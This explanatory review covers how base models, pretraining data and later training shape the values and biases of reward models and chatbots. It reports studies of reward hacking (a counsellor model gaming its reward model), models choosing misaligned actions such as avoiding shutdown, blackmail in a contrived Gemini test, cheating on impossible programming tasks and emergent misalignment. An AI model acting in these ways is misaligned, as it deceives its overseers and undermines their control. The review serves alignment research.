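A token with a probability of 1% in one model and 50% in the other scores about 1. A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a hundred million has a log ratio more than twice as large, but it scores almost zero. To validate the measure, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those words had the ten highest scores.

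When Gemma 2 2B was compared with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. These models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the difference generally grew with size. The leaning therefore exists before reward training and is not limited to small models.

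### What happened as the preference data grew

For the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They used the full Skywork data set, which has about 77,000 preferences, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score every token in its vocabulary.

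In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The models were still changing after that. Between step 4,000 and the end of the run at step 9,578, about one in eight pairs of tokens switched order in the Llama model's ranking.

A plateau within one run doesn't prove that a bias will persist. A gap remained in this run, but finished models trained on more data were closer together, and with about 100,000 preferences the gap had nearly closed. The model may have learned all it can about the value from that run's comparisons, in which case new comparisons could narrow the gap further. The learning rate may also have become too low for the weights to change much.

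The runs on larger data sets also trained for longer, so the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of more steps. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so 13,000 preferences took about 1,600 steps and 106,000 took about 13,000. The plateau in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap. A direct test would be to train on the 13,000 preferences for 13,000 steps and check whether the gap stays as wide as it was after 1,600 steps.

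The 100,000 figure is not a general threshold either. When Christian and colleagues added a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. After 106,000 preferences from the Skywork data, its difference from the other two had not narrowed and may have widened.

A clear difference between agency and communion also remained after training on the largest data set in the comparison. Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on about 632,000 preferences, followed by the Skywork data. Their method adds a regularising term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The term may also preserve the base model's values, much as a KL penalty does, but no one has tested this by training matching models without it.

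These experiments have other limits:

- The controlled runs used models with only 2 billion to 3 billion parameters. Larger base models differ more in the probabilities they give to "Freedom" and "Love", so they might need more data, but the team did not test this.
- Training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias.
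- The answers were single words. The 2025 paper found similar patterns when it searched for longer high-scoring answers, but those were short strings of tokens and not the paragraphs a chatbot writes.
- The runs tracked two dimensions of value, and others may fade at different rates.

Even a gap of zero would show only that the choice of base model had stopped mattering. The 2025 paper compared reward models with volunteers on EloEverything, a website where the volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. The volunteers put "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the volunteers are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not. A developer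 still needs a human standard as well as a second base model, especially since a bias shared by the raters, such as one caused by strain, would affect both models equally.

### Telling slow fading from a floor

Suppose the gap between two reward models, on some fixed scale, is 0.40 after 13,000 comparisons. The two curves to fit are

gap = C × n^(−α)

gap = F + C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of comparisons, α sets the speed of fading and F is the floor. The following numbers are invented.

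| Comparisons | Square-root fading to zero | Square-root fading to a floor of 0.15 | Fourth-root fading to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 27,000 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 53,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 106,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

At 106,000 comparisons, all three gaps are still well above zero and still falling. If the developer knew that the bias faded with the square root of the data, a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.14 would be good evidence of a floor. But the developer usually doesn't know the exponent α. At every size up to 106,000, a bias that fades with the fourth root of the data and eventually disappears stays within 0.01 of the bias with a floor, which never disappears.

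Repeating the runs on small datasets is a poor way to tell the last two columns apart. If the gap varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05, the developer would need about 200 repeats at 27,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them, but only about ten at a million or three at ten million.

Scaling laws, which predict how a language model's loss falls as training grows, use curves of the same form and have the same problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the estimated exponents differ by a factor of almost two. The last two columns of the table differ by the same factor. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) constructs an example in which two curves are both within 1% of the best possible fit, but one implies that reaching a certain loss would take about 75 times as much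 computation as the other. On four sets of real results, curves that fit at least as well as the one found by the standard method gave computation estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the nearly optimal curves instead of a single best fit. For the gap in the table, such a forecast from the first four sizes would include both a floor of 0.15 and no floor.

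The true curve may not be a power law either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of preferences from 600 to 300,000 and measures how much the resulting reward model can improve the answers it selects. The improvement followed the square root of the logarithm of the data size (R² = 0.992), but the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). A 500-fold range of data did not clearly separate the two curves, and Christian and colleagues' controlled runs covered only an eightfold range.

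A floor is more believable when there is a separate reason to expect one, such as two features that always vary together in the comparisons. The developer can then add comparisons where the features vary independently and see whether the floor drops.

### Retraining a reward model against its known exploits

A developer who finds a persistent bias may try to remove it by adding training data that targets it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on a model that acts as a clinical counsellor. Their reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on the judgements of clinical psychologists. When they trained the counsellor to maximise the reward model's score, the score kept rising, but performance on a separate benchmark with simulated patients peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell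 to 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

In a parallel run, another language model inspected samples of the counsellor's replies and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to overrate, such as asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. The team then built about 15,000 new pairs, each with one reply that had none of these habits and one that had at least one, and retrained the reward model on both the old and new data.

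The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, almost unchanged from 78.48%. A counsellor trained against it again improved on the benchmarks and then declined while the reward kept rising. This time the inspecting model listed 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. One was ending a conversation with a bare "Night," and another was asking patients what they had noticed during an exercise they had not yet tried. A few of the old habits returned, including stacking questions and repeating the patient's words back to them.

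The curt farewells look like an overcorrection, since many of the original habits made replies longer. The new pairs may also have passed on some of the original model's other biases, because the team chose the preferred replies from the quarter that the original model scored highest. But the two lists don't measure how much each of the 20 original biases faded. The inspecting model might have produced a somewhat different list even if the reward model had stayed the same. To measure the fading, the developer would compare the old and new reward models on pairs of replies that differ in only one of the 20 habits.

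Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with an added length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the model was trained without the penalty. This is probably because hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to prefer confident answers, so a model penalized for length drops its hedges first.

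*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward. The outcome also depends on which answers the chatbot produces after training against the corrected reward model. None of the 30 published correction studies the paper surveys reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

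Correcting several biases together may work better than correcting one. In *BiasReducer* (2026), combining corrections for several attributes gave higher average accuracy on three benchmarks than choosing a single correction. But the proof covers accuracy on fixed pairs, so this result alone cannot rule out substitution. Some biases are also hard to separate from useful behaviour. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position by deleting a few directions from a reward model's internal activations. When they tried this with sycophancy, the model favoured agreement with users less, whether the users were right or wrong.

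After each correction, a developer should therefore train a chatbot briefly against the new reward model, or have the reward model pick the best of many candidate answers, and measure several biases in the results. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting chatbots. The developer should also test for biases corrected in earlier rounds, since stacked questions came back even after retraining. An independent measure of quality is also needed, because these tests can detect only the biases that someone has thought to include.

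## What early training leaves behind in finished language models

Reward models can inherit values from their base models, and finished chatbots can too. The most direct tests change one ingredient of early training and keep every later stage the same. If a trait survives, there are several possible reasons:

- The model learned it early, before other features had formed.
- It rests on far more data than later training supplies.
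- Later training contained little evidence against it.
- Later training concerned a different subject and left the trait alone.

If a bias persists because it was learned early, developers have to act during pretraining, but if it persists because the later evidence was weak, better examples in post-training (the stages after pretraining) may be enough.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

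People write a great deal about AI systems that deceive or rebel, and language models train on that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse when they are told that they are AI assistants. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a last stage called midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary text, and another on the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

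The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI system pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on questions drawn from articles. Training on documents about good conduct cut this to 9%. These synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, so Tice and colleagues also held back 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. The rate on those questions fell from 40% to 6%.

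All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs. The last column of the table gives the results on the article questions when the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
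| None | | 45% | 34% |
| None, and text about AI removed | | 31% | 28% |
| Good conduct | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good conduct | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good conduct | Extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Bad conduct | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad conduct | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad conduct | Extra billion tokens at the end | 74% | 43% |

The effect of the documents about good conduct clearly outlasted post-training, but the table doesn't show that they had to come early. Documents added only in midtraining, about the last 10% of base training, gave 20 of the 25 points of improvement. Without a system prompt, they gave only about half of the improvement, while documents added at the very end still gave about 90%. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the version that included it throughout.

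Late documents had a larger effect at first but then lost more of it. For the model with good-conduct documents throughout, about three quarters of the gap from the baseline, measured in log odds, remained after post-training. The share was 45% for documents added in midtraining and 35% for those added at the end. Early learning may be more durable, or eleven times as much text may simply be harder to offset. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no model saw the documents early and then stopped seeing them.

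The effect of documents about bad conduct is harder to explain. Spread throughout training, they raised the misaligned rate to 51%, but after post-training that model's rate was 21%, below the baseline's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. But adding the same kind of document late in training left the final rate above the baseline. Nobody has explained why the first model's misaligned rate also dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the share of bad-conduct documents had not changed.

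Chance may account for part of this result. The models given the documents late branched off from the baseline's pretraining run, while those given them throughout came from separate runs with the data in a different order. There was only one run of each kind. The baseline was also the most likely to choose an answer by its position. Averaging over both answer orders pulls its score towards 50%, which may exaggerate the gap.

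The post-training signal was also weak. Most of the safety examples dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. The DPO stage used β = 5. With the standard loss, even a preference shared by 90% of raters would then change the odds by a factor of only 1.6. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size trained without these synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time with the same system prompt. They differ from the baseline in many ways, but their results show that a model can reach a low rate without the documents.

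Post-training removed most of the differences that pretraining had produced in the base models' scores on tests of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits. Stories about virtuous AI characters, added during midtraining, reduced misaligned choices much less than documents that described specific high-stakes decisions. The synthetic documents about good conduct lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

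### Does safety data work better from the start?

If early data has a special influence, safety material should work best when it is included from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In some runs they also inserted a marker into harmful text. Each model trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the safety material was then added to the mix until the end. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

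With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% did best.

Including the safety material from the start (0%) worked best for a generation method that uses the marker. The method follows ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. It depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content, which longer exposure probably strengthens. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text most easily in the internal representations of models that had the safety material from the start.

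Models that started seeing safety material earlier also saw more of it. Starting at 0% of pretraining gives two and a half times as much exposure as starting at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more material did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. The results count against a simple rule that earlier is better. They can't show how long the effects of early safety material last once exposure stops, because every model that had the material kept receiving it until pretraining ended.

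### Differences between starting models

Another approach takes existing models and follows them through the same preference training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did this with a theory of polite speech from psychology. Suppose someone bakes a cake that you would give one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. "It was terrible" is informative, "it was amazing" is kind, and "it wasn't amazing" is a compromise. The theory gives each remark a total value:

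value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Here "impression" measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker chooses a remark with probability proportional to exp(α × value), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the remark with the highest value. Fitting this formula to a model's choices estimates the three weights.

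The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total, and estimated the weights at regular intervals. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with both data sets and both methods. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, but neither data set made the two models converge.

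One measure that behaved differently was the balance between kindness and information that a speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. PPO brought all four of its combinations to about 0.7, whereas DPO brought Qwen close to 1 and left Llama lower. A difference between models that persists under one training method can therefore disappear under another.

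Murthy and colleagues' experiment shows that the starting model matters, but not which part of its history is responsible. They attribute the lasting differences to the base model and its pretraining data, but they started from versions that Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions. That post-training could be the source, as could the architecture. They also made only one pass through the data for SFT and one for preference training. As with the reward models of Christian and colleagues, more data might have narrowed the gap.

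### Traits that survive filtering

To find which training stage produces Gemini's safety-relevant properties, Google DeepMind's interpretability team left one out, applying Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data to a model that had only been through pretraining. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update, the team concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of these properties, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning do not. The result surprised them, and they do not extend it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. It also does not show how much pretraining and SFT each contribute.

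Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) reports that deleting the SFT examples that display a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly at removing it. If SFT were the main source of the trait, the deletion should remove it. The team examined three "hereditary traits" that appeared in Gemini after SFT alone but not in other models: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They measured confusion about the date with 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026.

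Suppose 5% of the SFT examples show a trait and a filter removes nine in ten of them. SFT pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, so the trait should then appear in about 0.5% of the model's responses. If it still appears in about 5%, the deleted examples were not its main source.

The team discusses seven other possible causes. One plausible reason is that deleting examples adds no evidence against the trait. For instance, a model pretrained mostly on older text may treat an earlier year as the present. Removing conversations with the wrong date would not correct that assumption, but adding conversations with the right date would. The pretraining experiment fits this explanation, since adding examples of good conduct reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did.

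### Does alignment spring back?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that pretraining actively pulls a model back, an effect they call elasticity. They report that a fine-tuned model returns towards its pretrained behaviour when it trains on a small amount of further data, and offer a theorem and experiments.

The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A word to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so likely text takes few bits, and the training loss is also the average length of the code. Ji and colleagues imagine one model compressing three data sets together, with a huge set for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. If the pretraining set is k times the size of the alignment set, then as the third set grows, the model's fit to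 the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment sets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of the possible responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest. It also assumes that this distribution has the same parameters for every data set and that the data sets are independent. Ji and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main limitation of their theory.

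The theorem has more serious problems, the first being that it pools all the data, so its result depends on the volume of data and would be the same if alignment came first. It also compares two very small effects. In the proof, the rate of change is roughly proportional to 1/k for the alignment data and 1/k² for the pretraining data. If k is 1,000, these are around a thousandth and a millionth, too small to explain why a few hundred examples can undo alignment. The direction of the effect is also unclear. The paper defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean a better fit, but it describes an increase as a worse one.

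The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of each model during SFT. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. The second kind of training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on Alpaca. But the two kinds of training used different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model was easier to change.

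The rebound experiments are more convincing. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Rebound also appeared when the team reversed the order, with negative examples first.

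Gradient descent explains part of this, because a model that starts further from the new target has a larger error and so moves faster at first. But that doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up worse. The effect of longer pretraining may have another cause, since Springer and colleagues found that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to any change in their weights. The second round of training also directly taught the opposite behaviour, so these experiments cannot easily distinguish a pull towards pretraining from ordinary learning.

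Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject is a better test, because it does not teach the old behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions. Each run used 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000, chosen either at random or by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights. They then measured how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded.

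| Examples used | Successful attacks, Qwen 2.5 7B | Successful attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients also left the models' predictions closest to those of the pretrained versions and furthest from those of the aligned versions. This supports elasticity, but the models may also partly have been losing their conversational style, since many of these examples had very short answers and aligned models usually give long ones. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found weak to moderate evidence of this in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call the finding preliminary.

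Tice and colleagues found no such reversion. They fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the rate of misaligned choices generally stayed where post-training had left it. Reversion should have been easiest to see in the model trained on documents about bad conduct throughout, since post-training had cut its rate of misaligned choices from 51% to 21%. But the two studies measured different things, and a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without becoming more likely to choose deception in a multiple-choice test. Together, they suggest that unrelated training can weaken some safety behaviour, but not that models generally revert to their pretrained behaviour.

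### Values learned late

In June 2026, OpenAI published evidence that values taught in the last stage of training can be broad and hard to remove, which counts against the view that alignment is bound to be superficial. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The reward depended on how well each answer displayed the relevant trait. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard data.

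The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that were separate from the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. The benefits also extended beyond the subject of the added conversations. When those conversations were all about health, the model still scored higher than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations. On one test of impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

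As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came from rewarding the traits, since neither the subject of the conversations nor the extra training was enough to produce it.

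This is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning contributes little to Gemini's safety properties. A stage of training can leave values unchanged because its rewards barely depend on them, as Bhatia and colleagues found when the paired answers in preference data took nearly the same stance. The OpenAI experiment also makes it less clear what counts as training on a different subject, since health conversations changed how the model behaved in programming tasks, presumably because both call for honesty.

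The evidence on durability is weaker. The team tested durability by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. This kind of narrow training can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

| Evaluation | Fall in score, model before reinforcement learning | Fall in score, model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
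| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model trained on beneficial traits learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated much less. However, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning. Any long run of reinforcement learning might have made the first model's behaviour more stable, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say that they have not isolated the cause. The test lacked a model given the same amount of standard reinforcement learning and then fine-tuned on the same bad advice.

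In a separate test that did use the matched comparison model, instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score from 0.40 to 0.14. The score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell less, from 0.46 to 0.34. This shows resistance to harmful prompts, but that resistance may not extend to harmful training.

Early training gave no such protection in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining was consistently better than the others. The two studies used very different models and methods, so they do not prove that late training is more durable. But they don't support the idea that values from pretraining are the hardest to change.

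### How to isolate the effect of timing

A developer could test whether documents seen early have a longer-lasting effect by putting the same documents in the first tenth of one model's pretraining and the last tenth of another's. Both models would see the same total data and go through the same post-training. If a larger share of the effect survived in the model that saw the documents early, timing would be the likely reason, because the number of documents is the same. Repeating the comparison with ten times as many documents would show whether volume also makes the effect last longer.

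The developer should also split each model into two copies before post-training. One copy would train on examples that directly oppose the trait, and the other on the same number of unrelated examples. If the trait survives only in the second copy, it lasted because the later evidence against it was weak. If it survives in both, and more strongly in the models that learned it early, that would be good evidence of path dependence.

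Each arrangement needs several random seeds. If the final rate of misaligned choices varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, three runs per arrangement give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two arrangements. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from start to finish costs about $35,000, so the six runs would cost about $210,000, plus the extra post-training.
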